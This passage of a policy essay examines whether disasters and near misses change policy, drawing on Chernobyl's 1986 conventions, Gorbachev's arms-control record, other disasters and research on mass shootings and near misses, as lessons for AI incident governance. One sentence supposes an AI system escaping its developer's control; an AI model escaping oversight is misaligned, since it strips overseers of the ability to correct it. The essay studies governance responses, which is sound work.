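The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant led governments to adopt two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months. Its effect on nuclear weapons policy is much harder to establish. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, said the accident showed what a nuclear war would mean, and urged governments to abolish nuclear weapons. But he had already published a plan to abolish them in January 1986, three months before the explosion.

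### The first three days

Early on 26 April 1986, the plant's operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the plant's equipment until the emergency generators started. They had switched off several protective systems, and the reactor's design made it unstable at low power. It exploded and burned, and the wind carried radioactive material across Europe.

According to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of Soviet and American records, the first official report to the Politburo said that firefighters had put out the fire by 3.30 a.m., that the core was cooling and that nobody needed to evacuate. By the next day the government knew the report was wrong and ordered the evacuation of Pripyat, the town of 45,000 beside the plant. The country's civil defence organisation urged the government to inform the population promptly, according to *Political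 Fallout* (2017), but the government announced nothing.

On 28 April workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected unusually high radiation, and Sweden pressed Moscow for an explanation. The Politburo discussed the accident the same day. According to the minutes in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986), Gorbachev called for a quick statement, Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the radioactive cloud anyway, and Andrei Gromyko wanted wording that would not cause panic. That evening Soviet television broadcast a four-sentence statement, reproduced in RFE/RL's *Breaking The News*, that mentioned a damaged reactor and help for the injured but not radiation.

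Gorbachev has a fair excuse for the first day. He wrote in *Gorbachev weighs Chernobyl legacy* (2006) that the leadership did not realise until the evening of 26 April that the reactor had exploded, and the misleading first report is consistent with this. The excuse doesn't cover the next two days. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, told the Politburo on 28 April that the cloud had reached Vilnius, nearly 500 kilometres from the plant, on 27 April. Yet in September the head of the Soviet delegation in Vienna blamed the delay partly on a failure to realise that contamination would leave the country.

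The delay probably harmed people's health. Half of the radioactive iodine decays every eight days, so it does most of its damage early, particularly to children who drink contaminated milk. A Soviet prosecutor later wrote that 1.5 million people, including 160,000 children under seven, lived in the area with the most iodine. Officials could at least have warned parents immediately not to give their children local milk.

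### What the two conventions require

The Convention on Early Notification applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The government responsible must warn the countries at risk "forthwith". The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) gives the full text. The convention covers reactors "wherever located", fuel plants, waste sites, transport and the radioactive power sources on satellites. A government must report when and where the accident happened, then send what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its protective measures. It can do this directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body for civil nuclear power. Each country must keep a contact point available at all hours.

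The second convention, on assistance, lets a country ask others for experts, equipment, medical treatment or temporary homes for evacuees after an accident. A country that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and say so, but it doesn't have to help. Unless the countries agree otherwise, the one that asked remains in charge of the work on its own territory. These terms appear in the draft that the IAEA's board sent to governments in *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The convention also protects the helpers from arrest and lawsuits.

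Neither convention penalises a government that breaks it. Countries can opt out of arbitration or the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice when they join the notification convention.

### What governments left out

Under the notification convention, governments "may" report accidents involving nuclear weapons but do not have to. Many delegations objected, so the five nuclear powers promised separately to disclose any weapons accident likely to affect a neighbouring country, as the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported. On 3 October, a week after the signing, an explosion in a missile tube crippled the Soviet nuclear submarine K-219 in the Atlantic. Moscow told Washington and announced the accident the next day, much faster than it had announced Chernobyl.

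The Netherlands wanted governments to report any accident that required an emergency response outside the plant, whether or not radiation seemed likely to cross a border. The conference referred the proposal to the IAEA's board for later discussion. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

The Dutch had identified a real weakness, because the country that has the accident also decides whether it could affect other countries. A government that wants to keep quiet can say it expected the radiation to remain within its borders, which is close to what the Soviet delegation said about Chernobyl. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied having had an accident, and no government ever reported one.

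Governments also put off the question of compensation. West European countries said Chernobyl had cost them hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly in contaminated food. The Soviet Union refused to discuss paying, arguing that the West European restrictions on food had been unnecessary and that international law had no procedure for deciding who was liable.

### Why it took only five months

In early May the leaders of seven industrial democracies, meeting in Tokyo, called for countries to share more information about nuclear accidents. On 14 May Gorbachev proposed an international warning system and a conference in Vienna. A week later the IAEA's board ordered work on a draft. Experts from 62 countries met on 21 July and agreed on both texts by consensus on 15 August. The conference adopted them on 26 September, and fifty countries signed that day.

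Only three countries had to accept the notification convention for it to take effect, which it did on 27 October. The assistance convention followed in February 1987.

Ben Norman's review in The Option Space attributes this speed largely to the IAEA, which had technical and legal staff and included the Soviet Union as a member. Without the agency, he argues, governments might have spent years finding a forum that both sides of the Cold War trusted. The harm had also plainly crossed borders, and everybody knew which reactor it came from.

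The agency also already had most of the wording. In February 1982 its board had asked for a study of how countries could help each other after a nuclear accident. One group of experts wrote the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984), published that January. Another group, with members from 19 countries including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in May 1984 and wrote the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). Under these guidelines, a country should report a release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The convention uses the same phrase, and it closely follows the guidelines in its list of what a government must report and its requirement for contact points that are always available.

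The drafters still had decisions to make. The guidelines had recommended arrangements between neighbouring countries, and Sweden has no land border with the former Soviet Union, so even a government that followed them might not have alerted Stockholm. The guidelines had also treated everything governments told each other as confidential, whereas the convention lets governments use the information freely unless the sender asks them not to. The biggest change was that reporting became compulsory. When reporters asked Blix what difference the convention would have made in April, he said there was "a difference between guidelines and an obligation". Soviet experts had helped to write the guidelines, but the Soviet government ignored them fifteen months after they were published.

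The remedy also suited almost everyone who had to approve it. Warning a neighbour places little burden on a government, and the delegates, many of whom ran national nuclear programmes, hoped the conventions would restore public confidence in nuclear power. Blix said there was "no mood of dismantling nuclear power" among the agency's members. Gorbachev, whose government had failed to warn its neighbours, gained by proposing the system himself.

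Chernobyl is therefore the clearest case of a ready-made policy being adopted during a crisis window, but the policy was modest. Government experts, rather than a campaign group, had drafted it over several years without expecting it to become law. The eight criteria that Gomez and colleagues propose for escalating AI incidents could serve a similar purpose, and would be more likely to do so if American and Chinese officials worked through them together before a crisis.

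### The convention that took eight years

The two conventions deal with what happens after an accident. Rules on how to run a reactor safely took much longer, because they affect how each country produces its electricity. The IAEA quickly expanded its voluntary work, raising its yearly safety budget from $6 million to $8 million and planning to increase its inspections of plant operations from three a year to about twenty by 1988. But governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until June 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and it took effect in October 1996.

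Countries that join this convention promise to have a nuclear regulator separate from the bodies promoting nuclear power, to make plant operators responsible for safety, and to prepare for emergencies. Every three years they submit reports on their own plants and question one another about them. The convention sets no detailed technical standards and has no penalties. A country should shut down a reactor it can't make safe, but it may consider its need for electricity when deciding how soon.

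The Soviet leadership had faced the same difficulty in July 1986. A government commission reported that Chernobyl-type reactors, called RBMKs, did not meet modern safety requirements. It recommended finishing the six already under construction but planning no more, according to the working record in the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986). A safety official told the meeting that 40 percent of Soviet nuclear plants used the design. Closing those plants would have left a large gap in the electricity supply.

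Other kinds of pressure eventually closed some of the RBMK reactors. The European Union made Lithuania promise to shut its two as a condition of membership, and Western governments offered Ukraine money to close the last reactor at Chernobyl, which it did in December 2000. Russia still runs several RBMKs.

### What Gorbachev said about nuclear weapons

Within days, Soviet officials began comparing the accident to nuclear war. On 4 May Georgy Arbatov, who ran the main Soviet institute for the study of the United States, said on a BBC phone-in that the accident was like one nuclear bomb exploding in the atmosphere (the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Likened to A-Bomb Blast* (1986)).

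Gorbachev first spoke publicly about the accident on 14 May, in a televised address. He said it had shown "what an abyss will open if nuclear war befalls mankind" (translation printed in the Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Says the ‘Worst Is Over,’ Blasts West ‘Lies’*, 1986). He extended the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests until 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and offered to meet President Reagan in any European capital or in Hiroshima to agree on a test ban.

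In the address, Gorbachev accused the United States and its allies of spreading lies about the accident to discredit Soviet disarmament proposals. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning* (1986) reported that his harshness surprised Western diplomats in Moscow. The White House rejected his accusations the same day in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1986), and said that Washington was still waiting for a constructive Soviet reply on cutting strategic weapons. The United States continued to test nuclear weapons.

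Gorbachev's private remarks are better evidence of what he believed than his public ones, because a leader who wants to win over foreign opinion has reasons to invoke a disaster. In his aide Anatoly Chernyaev's notes from a Politburo meeting on 5 June 1986, Gorbachev says that after one or two more such accidents, "we would get it worse than from a total nuclear war" (*CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 5, 1986*). On 3 July the defence minister compared Chernobyl to a weapon of mass destruction, and Gorbachev called it "close to the use of a weapon of mass destruction" (*Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl*).

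These remarks show that the accident shook him, but he was not talking about disarmament. In June he was demanding that officials prevent another accident, and he turned immediately to what this one had cost. The July meeting dealt with reactor design, the electricity supply and whom to punish. Neither set of notes records a decision about weapons. The National Security Archive's editors read the June remark as linking Chernobyl to the threat of nuclear weapons. That is possible, but the remark makes at least as much sense as a warning to careless ministers.

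### What he had already proposed

Most of Gorbachev's arms control proposals after the accident were older than the accident.

| Subject | Before 26 April 1986 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Abolishing nuclear weapons | In January he publishes a plan to do it in three stages by 2000 | He repeats the plan in May and June |
| Nuclear tests | He stops testing in August 1985, but on 11 April 1986, after an American test, his government says it is free to resume | He extends the moratorium in May and August; testing resumes in February 1987 |
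| On-site inspection | He offers it in January for nuclear weapons and on 18 April for armies in Europe | The Soviet Union accepts it at Stockholm in August |
| Missiles in Europe | The January plan would remove all American and Soviet medium-range missiles | He offers this again at Reykjavik in October |

In his own statements in 1986, Gorbachev also claimed to be continuing the policy he held before the accident. In the Russian text of the May address, *Выступление М.С.Горбачева по советскому телевидению (Чернобыль)*, he said that Chernobyl had strengthened his conviction that the foreign policy adopted at the Party Congress that winter was right. A few weeks later he wrote to Blix that his existing programme for abolishing nuclear weapons met the needs of the nuclear age (Gorbachev (1986), in *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev*). Margaret Thatcher received a very similar letter.

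The Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing is the best evidence that Chernobyl changed something. Two weeks before the accident, the Soviet government had declared itself free to test again. On 14 May Gorbachev extended the moratorium and said that public attention to nuclear questions had played a part. He might have extended it anyway, since the Soviet Union had not yet resumed testing. But Chernobyl gave him a good reason to, and a nuclear test would have been awkward while Europeans were throwing away milk contaminated by the accident.

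Some Americans regarded all this as publicity. Jack Matlock, who had helped draft Reagan's 1984 speech, complained in a memo about a Soviet "public propaganda campaign on arms control" and said Gorbachev preferred public proposals to private talks. He thought the accident had been a "PR fiasco" for Moscow but advised Reagan's staff not to exploit it too much, because doing so might corner Gorbachev. He also responded to the January proposal by sketching an American plan for eliminating nuclear weapons.

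### Inspectors at Stockholm

Thirty-five governments had been negotiating in Stockholm since January 1984 over how to make a surprise attack in Europe less likely. The West wanted the right to inspect military exercises, but the Soviet Union had long resisted inspections. On 29 August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, came to Stockholm and announced that the Soviet Union would accept them. Under the agreement reached in September, governments had to announce large exercises 42 days ahead and admit up to three inspections a year, with no right to refuse. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987.

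Chernobyl may have changed how Soviet leaders saw secrecy. Akhromeyev had reported to the Politburo on the spread of radiation on 28 April, and the army under him did much of the clean-up, so he had seen the harm secrecy could do. Eduard Shevardnadze, then foreign minister, wrote in his memoirs that the accident had torn a blindfold from the leaders' eyes.

Other events make the timing weaker evidence of Chernobyl's influence. Gorbachev had offered inspections of armies in Europe on 18 April, eight days before the accident. The conference was due to end on 19 September, so a government that wanted an agreement had to give way by about the end of August. When Gorbachev argued for openness in July, he excluded anything that was "a specifically military issue". The accident may well have weakened the generals' case for secrecy, but he was prepared to admit inspectors before it happened, and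 the conference deadline explains when the Soviet Union gave way.

### Reykjavik and the cost of the arms race

Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October. He proposed that each side halve its strategic weapons, that both remove their medium-range missiles from Europe, and that they keep to the treaty limiting missile defences for at least ten more years. Reagan suggested getting rid of all ballistic missiles, and for part of the last afternoon they discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. They parted without an agreement because Gorbachev wanted SDI research confined to laboratories, and Reagan refused.

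Much of what Gorbachev offered resembles the first stage of his January plan, which preceded the accident, so Chernobyl is not needed to explain it. Economic pressure explains more of it. The Soviet Union spent a far larger share of its national income on its armed forces than the United States did, and the price of oil, its main source of foreign currency, more than halved between late 1985 and the summer of 1986. While preparing for Reykjavik, Gorbachev told officials that the country would lose another round of the arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities.

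Chernobyl added to these costs, so the two explanations overlap. By 5 June 1986 the accident had cost 1.8 billion roubles in lost production and about 2 billion in spending on the site, together roughly 1 percent of a Soviet state budget of about 400 billion. The cost grew much larger over the following years, but in 1986 it was too small to force disarmament.

Economic pressure is also an incomplete explanation, because the Soviet economy had been in trouble since the 1970s and Gorbachev's predecessors had responded by building more missiles. Cutting the arsenal required a leader who thought the country would be safe with fewer of them, as Gorbachev evidently did by January 1986.

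Gorbachev dropped the SDI condition for missiles in Europe ten months after Chernobyl. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, had opposed any such condition, and Time's *Of Arms and Reforms* (1987) noted that Gorbachev's new offer came close to Sakharov's position. Sakharov also took Chernobyl seriously, but he concluded from it that engineers should build reactors underground.

Later recollections give the accident a much larger role. In an essay for its twentieth anniversary, Gorbachev suggested that Chernobyl, even more than his own reforms, was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet Union's collapse. By then he had good reason to see it that way, since he had founded an environmental organisation, was campaigning for nuclear disarmament, and knew that the country had fallen apart five years after the explosion. His memory may still be accurate, but historians should give more weight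 to his account from 1986, when he described the accident as confirming his policy. Without Chernobyl, he would probably still have gone to Reykjavik and signed the INF Treaty. He might have been less impatient about it, and he would have found it harder to argue with officials who wanted to keep everything secret.

### Secrecy after the accident

Gorbachev had been calling for more openness, or *glasnost*, before the accident, but he did not practise it at first. In his television address he said that 299 people were in hospital with radiation sickness. Two days earlier, a secret Politburo group had counted 345 people with symptoms of radiation sickness, among 10,198 in hospital for examination or treatment. On 8 May the health ministry had raised the public's permitted radiation dose tenfold. One critic at the time, in the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Openness Goes Up in Smoke*, accused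 him of returning to his predecessors' secrecy.

By July Gorbachev was arguing the opposite. He told the Politburo that "openness would be a great victory for us" and that the government should honestly inform its allies, the IAEA and the world. His argument was partly practical, since the West already knew what had happened. At the same meeting the energy minister said that foreign specialists had modelled the accident, and asked whether Soviet officials were now supposed to lie to the IAEA. Gorbachev also told his colleagues not to rush to publish anything about the meeting.

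In August a Soviet delegation gave the IAEA a long account of the accident, much franker than foreign experts had expected. The delegation mostly blamed the operators, although the Politburo had heard in July that the reactor's control rods, which should slow the reaction, could speed it up for a moment as they entered the core. The agency's advisers revised their own account to put more weight on the design only in 1992.

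Concealment helped turn the accident into a political grievance. In Ukraine and Belarus, people who learned years later that they had been living on contaminated land wanted to know who had decided not to tell them. Newspapers printed detailed maps of the contamination in 1989. In December 1991, as officials were loading the archives into cars, Alla Yaroshinskaya, a Ukrainian journalist who had won a seat in the Soviet parliament, copied the secret protocols. She kept the original of the first one and put a photocopy back in the safe. She wrote that the documents showed the leaders had invented one truth for the East, another for the West and a third for the IAEA (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

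Secrecy had also hidden earlier warnings from plant operators. Soviet nuclear plants had made 1,042 emergency shutdowns in the previous five years, 104 of them at Chernobyl. Part of another reactor at Chernobyl had been destroyed in 1982, and a similar accident had happened near Leningrad in 1975. Viktor Bryukhanov, who had run Chernobyl since 1970, told the Politburo that he and his staff had not known about the Leningrad accident. The 1986 conventions would not have helped him, because they require governments to warn other countries about radiation but not to tell their own operators about near misses. For AI companies, the agency in Ortega's incident regime comes closer to what Bryukhanov needed, because it could pass on what it learned from one company's failure to the rest.

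## How often do disasters and near misses change policy?

The Cuban missile crisis, the 1983 war scare and Chernobyl are well known to people who write about AI policy partly because agreements followed them. Choosing cases by their outcome is selection bias, and it makes crises look more likely to lead to agreements than they are. Few people cite the Berlin crisis of 1961 as a model for AI, because the superpowers responded to it by testing more nuclear weapons.

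A fair estimate would also count the crises after which nothing changed and the agreements that governments reached without a crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments concluded a major agreement in 10 of 50 years that followed a serious crisis and in 20 of 100 quiet years. Someone who looked only at the first ten agreements might conclude that crises lead to agreements, but the rate is 20 percent either way, so the crises made no difference. Real agreements from quiet times include the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which governments negotiated before any disaster had occurred in Antarctica or space.

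### Norman's five conditions

Ben Norman's review of past disasters partly avoids this bias, because he included cases in which little happened. He chose events that are well documented, that people often mention in discussions of AI governance, and that differed in how much international cooperation followed. He concluded that a shock is more likely to produce an international agreement if five conditions already hold:

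- An institution exists with the expertise and standing to bring governments together and draft a text.
- Everyone can see what caused the harm.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The governments that matter have political reasons to cooperate.
- A technical or legal solution is available.

Chernobyl met all five, but Three Mile Island did not. On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Pennsylvania plant, and although very little radiation escaped, about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and its cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier. The United States reformed operator training and emergency planning, and its regulators approved no new commercial reactor until 2012, though utilities had begun cancelling orders before the accident. France and the Netherlands sent observers, and the IAEA reviewed its safety standards, which stayed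 voluntary. Norman's explanation is that the accident harmed nobody outside the United States and exposed faults that Americans could correct themselves.

Most of the international effects of the Three Mile Island accident came after 1980. In December 1979 the American nuclear industry set up an institute whose inspectors compared plants with one another, which put managers under pressure from their peers. The IAEA also responded to the accident by starting visits to check how plants were run. After Chernobyl, operators around the world copied the American institute, and the IAEA expanded its visits.

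The discovery of the ozone hole is the case most like an alarming test result, because it was a measurement rather than an accident. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. In 1985 scientists reported that the layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Under the treaty, they have since eliminated 98 percent of the substances it controls, compared with 1990 levels.

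By 1985 the UN Environment Programme had already set up a forum for negotiation. DuPont, a leading producer, was working on substitutes and came to support limits. Although the Reagan administration disliked regulation, it pushed for a strong treaty, partly because the evidence had convinced George Shultz, the secretary of state. The treaty set modest cuts that governments could tighten later, and restricted trade with countries that did not join.

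One of Norman's conditions fits this case less well than he suggests, because governments signed the protocol before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. They acted on a well-supported theory and an alarming picture, which is encouraging for anyone who fears that AI policy will have to wait for proof.

Covid-19 caused harm worldwide, and the World Health Organization (WHO) already existed, but governments quarrelled over where the virus came from, and wealthy countries bought up vaccines that a shared scheme was meant to distribute fairly. In December 2021 WHO's members agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and they adopted one in 2025. WHO has no power to enforce it, the United States has not joined, and governments postponed the rules for sharing pathogens.

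By Norman's measure, earlier outbreaks had produced less. Governments revised the International Health Regulations after the SARS outbreak of 2003 and issued calls for better preparation after Ebola in 2014. Norman treats the 2005 revision as a change within an existing framework, not a new treaty. But the regulations bind WHO's members and require them to report any case of smallpox, a duty that Gomez and colleagues take as a model for AI incidents. How often shocks lead to agreements therefore depends on what counts as an agreement.

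The meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but internationally they led only to a non-binding action plan. Most of the radioactive material blew out over the Pacific, and the gap in international rules was less obvious because the duty to warn other countries had existed since 1986. The effect within a single country could be much larger. Germany, thousands of miles away, decided within months to close all its reactors.

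The table gives a rough grading of the four cases, based mostly on Norman's account.

| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned politics | Solution ready | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mostly domestic | Voluntary measures |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Not yet proven | Yes | Yes | Yes | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
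| Covid-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Weak treaty, 2025 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | Unclear | Partly | Non-binding plan |

An institution existed in all four cases, so they can't show how much difference one makes. Five yes-or-no conditions can also combine in 32 ways, and a handful of cases covers only a few of them. Norman identified the conditions after he knew the results, and "aligned politics" comes close to restating the outcome, because the best evidence that governments were ready to agree is usually that they agreed. He acknowledges much of this and says that his conditions overlap and should not be used for prediction. The 1963 hotline is a counterexample. The support of two governments was enough to establish it, though no international institution drafted it and the missile crisis had done no physical harm across borders.

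### Ten thousand floods, storms and earthquakes

Statistical studies can include forgotten disasters. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether countries that suffer more natural disasters do more to prepare for the next one.

The researchers measured policy using reports that governments filed under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a UN programme adopted in 2005. Each government scored its own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and teaching people about risk. For 85 countries, the researchers compared average scores from 2007–2011 with those from 2011–2015. They checked whether the change was related to the number of disasters in the first period, or to the deaths, economic losses and number of people affected. The disaster data came from a database of 10,976 events since 1970.

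Whether a disaster comes as a shock depends on what people are used to, so the study compared each country with its own past. Australia's 21 deaths from storms and floods were nearly three times its long-term average, while Canada's 15 were less than half of its own. Neither country's policy score changed much.

The relationship between disasters and policy change was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Of the 85 countries, 63 reported higher policy scores, but those with unusually bad years for disasters did not improve more than the rest. Japan reported no change after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Chile, which had also suffered exceptional losses, reported the second-largest improvement. The largest was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

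This is strong evidence against the simple idea that disasters cause reform, but weaker evidence against crisis windows. Governments scored themselves, and an official might give a country a lower score after a disaster because it had revealed how poor the country's preparations were, which would hide real reform. Four-year averages also can't detect a law that passes in the six weeks after an earthquake. And floods and storms are familiar, so a country that has had hundreds of them learns little from another one, while people may learn something new from the first serious accident with a new technology.

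### Mass shootings and the laws that follow

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, came closer to testing Kingdon's model because they looked at particular bills. They collected 20,409 gun bills introduced in American state legislatures between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. They counted an incident as a mass shooting if it killed at least four people and had no link to gangs or other crime, and they excluded most killings within families.

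Mass shootings are hard to predict, which makes it easier to measure their effect on policy. One study compared changes in gun legislation in states that had just had a shooting with changes in other states. This comparison removes trends common to all states, such as a nationwide rise in interest in guns that year. As a check, the study also assigned imaginary shootings to states at random and found that these had no effect.

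In the year after a mass shooting, legislators introduced about 15 percent more gun bills, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Mass shootings accounted for only 0.13 percent of gun deaths, but each death in one affected the number of bills roughly as much as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides, although that figure is imprecise. So a sudden, visible event draws far more political attention than the same harm spread over many small events, as Birkland's account of focusing events would predict.

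Attention did not reliably lead to new laws. The number of gun laws rose by about 9 percent overall, but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions more than doubled in the year after a shooting. The study found no significant overall effect on laws that tightened restrictions, whichever party was in power.

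DeLeo and colleagues' remark that school shootings seldom change the law is therefore only partly right. Advocates of tighter gun control had the more obvious response to a massacre, but gun-rights advocates also wanted to respond, by arming more people who could shoot back. After the 2018 high school shooting in Parkland, Florida, the state raised the minimum age for buying a rifle, and a year later it allowed teachers to carry guns in class.

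These numbers have limits. Eight people classified the laws from short summaries, two to each law, and the pairs agreed only 52 percent of the time. The researchers kept only the 37 percent of laws whose direction both readers agreed on. Their method also can't detect a response that affects the whole country at once. Shootings that killed ten or more people were followed by significantly more laws tightening restrictions, under both parties. This result rests on only eleven cases, but it suggests that the worst events may affect legislation differently from average events.

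### Who wins the argument

The political scientists Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell call the struggle after a crisis a "framing contest". In a 2009 article that drew on 15 such contests, they described three broad positions. Some people treat the event as an unfortunate incident that needs no great response. Others accept that it was serious but see it as a threat to existing policy, which they want to defend. A third group sees it as proof that the policy has failed and as an opportunity to replace it.

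Nohrstedt and colleagues note that after a disaster, government leaders sometimes promise to learn and reform, and sometimes insist that the existing system is sound. Leaders also have reasons to act hastily, since a dramatic measure shows determination whether or not it addresses the cause. In a divided policy area, the outcome depends on which groups can mobilise, how they explain the event, and whether they can gain access to official decision-making.

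Gun policy fits this description. During the period that Luca and colleagues studied, American gun control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership, and supporters of gun rights were more likely to write to politicians and give money. When a shooting put guns on the agenda, the better-organised side was better placed to use the opportunity. Organisation may not be the whole explanation, because the legislators who loosened the laws may have believed in looser laws. Still, the example supports the case for preparing policies before a crisis. It also complicates that case, because a crisis helps whichever side is ready, and the AI industry employs far more lobbyists than its critics do.

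Groups can also become better prepared between crises. Christopher Poliquin, one of the researchers, told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected gun control advocates, unlike earlier campaigners, to be well informed and "ready to promote specific policies" after future shootings.

### Why near misses often reassure people

Changing policy is harder after a near miss than after a disaster, because a near miss has no victims. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) counts only lucky escapes as near misses. A series of experiments has tested how people respond to them.

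In an experiment reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) paid students to operate a simulated Mars rover. Each day the students decided what the rover should do, and they could look up estimates of possible wheel damage. All of them saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about an earlier near miss. That group was more willing to take the risky option, although the near miss gave them no good reason to think the rover was safer.

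Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found the same pattern with natural disasters. People who knew about a near miss with flooding bought less flood insurance than others facing the same risk, and some bought none. In a second study, people who had escaped a hurricane by luck were less willing to evacuate before the next one. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters made the same mistake as the general public.

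Pilots also seem to judge decisions by their results. In one study, 142 pilots read fictional accounts of flights into uncertain weather and treated close calls much like safe flights, according to PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*.

It can be reasonable to find a near miss reassuring, since an event that ends safely is some evidence that the system works. How much it should worry people depends on what they notice about it. Suppose a machine has two safeguards. An engineer thinks the first fails in either 1 percent or 10 percent of years, with equal probability, and she knows the second works half the time when needed. One year the first safeguard fails and the second holds.

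In this example, which uses invented numbers, the chance that the first safeguard is the unreliable kind falls from 50 percent to 49 if she records only that there was no accident. If she records that the safeguard failed, the chance rises to 91 percent, because the failure was ten times as likely with an unreliable safeguard and the odds become ten to one. Both calculations are correct, but the first leaves out nearly all the information.

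In *Close encounters*, Dillon explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of near miss. People think of a "resilient" near miss as a disaster they avoided, and a "vulnerable" one as a disaster that almost happened. A hurricane that turns away from a city can be either, depending on whether people focus on the undamaged houses or on what the wind would have done to them. She thinks this framing affects behavior mainly by changing how dangerous the hazard feels, so people may estimate the same probability and still act differently.

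Advocates could respond to this by describing in detail the harm that an AI near miss would have caused. That should help, but the effect may be limited. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* notes that in this research even vulnerable near misses did not make people more careful than those who had heard of no near miss at all. A good explanation may therefore cancel the false reassurance without adding any alarm. The article also calls the research "unequivocal" that people find near misses more reassuring than alarming.

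That claim is too strong outside the laboratory. Many people evacuated before Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina in 1996. Two geographers, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, studied what they did when Hurricane Fran approached later that year, and found that the false alarm had played only a small part in their decisions. In 2019, researchers surveyed 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida as Hurricane Dorian approached. But when they surveyed 255 of the households again after the storm had missed them, they found that people had become less worried about floods, though that doesn't necessarily mean they prepared less.

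Unlike people choosing insurance, governments and companies can set up procedures to catch what individuals miss. Tinsley wrote in 2023 that near misses come before most man-made disasters, and that organisations often fail to learn from them, sometimes because of bad leadership and sometimes because of ordinary psychology. Leadership does seem to matter. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, NASA recorded its near misses better, and learned more from them, when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. The space shuttle Columbia, which broke apart in 2003, killing its crew of seven, launched when staff were reporting few near misses.

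These experiments also don't test how people respond to a near miss that reveals an unfamiliar danger, which could matter a great deal for AI. Participants faced familiar hazards and already had estimates of the risk, so they learned almost nothing new from the near miss. Many politicians have never seriously considered that an AI system might escape its developer's control, and a near miss could be their first evidence that this can happen.

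### From many events to one

Forecasters should start by assuming that a single AI accident is unlikely to produce any particular policy, especially a demanding one such as an international halt. The average disaster in these studies led to no measurable reform, or to more proposals than laws. Domestic rules are more likely than treaties, since Three Mile Island changed American regulation without producing an international agreement, and the Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first scientific warning.

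The details of the accident should then change the estimate. A reader of *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* expected a large AI disaster to bring strong regulation and international agreements, but thought small ones would not and worried that small ones were more likely. The gun data are consistent with this, but eleven cases are too few to locate the threshold. Nobody knows how many deaths from AI would correspond to ten deaths in a shooting.

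It is also unclear which past events an AI accident should be compared with. If people see it as one more software failure, the record of floods may be a fair guide. If they see it as the fault of a feared industry, Three Mile Island is a closer comparison, and strict rules are much more likely. Advocates compete to shape how people see the accident, so the relevant base rate depends partly on their efforts.

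None of these studies measured whether having a policy ready changes the result, so they don't settle the disagreement between advocates, who estimate a large effect, and sceptics, who estimate a small one. Testing this would require comparing similar disasters where reformers had a policy drafted in one case but not in the other. Nohrstedt and colleagues suggest comparing countries such as Chile and Japan, which both suffered exceptional losses but reported very different changes, to find out why.

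## Have the AI incidents of 2026 worked as warning shots?

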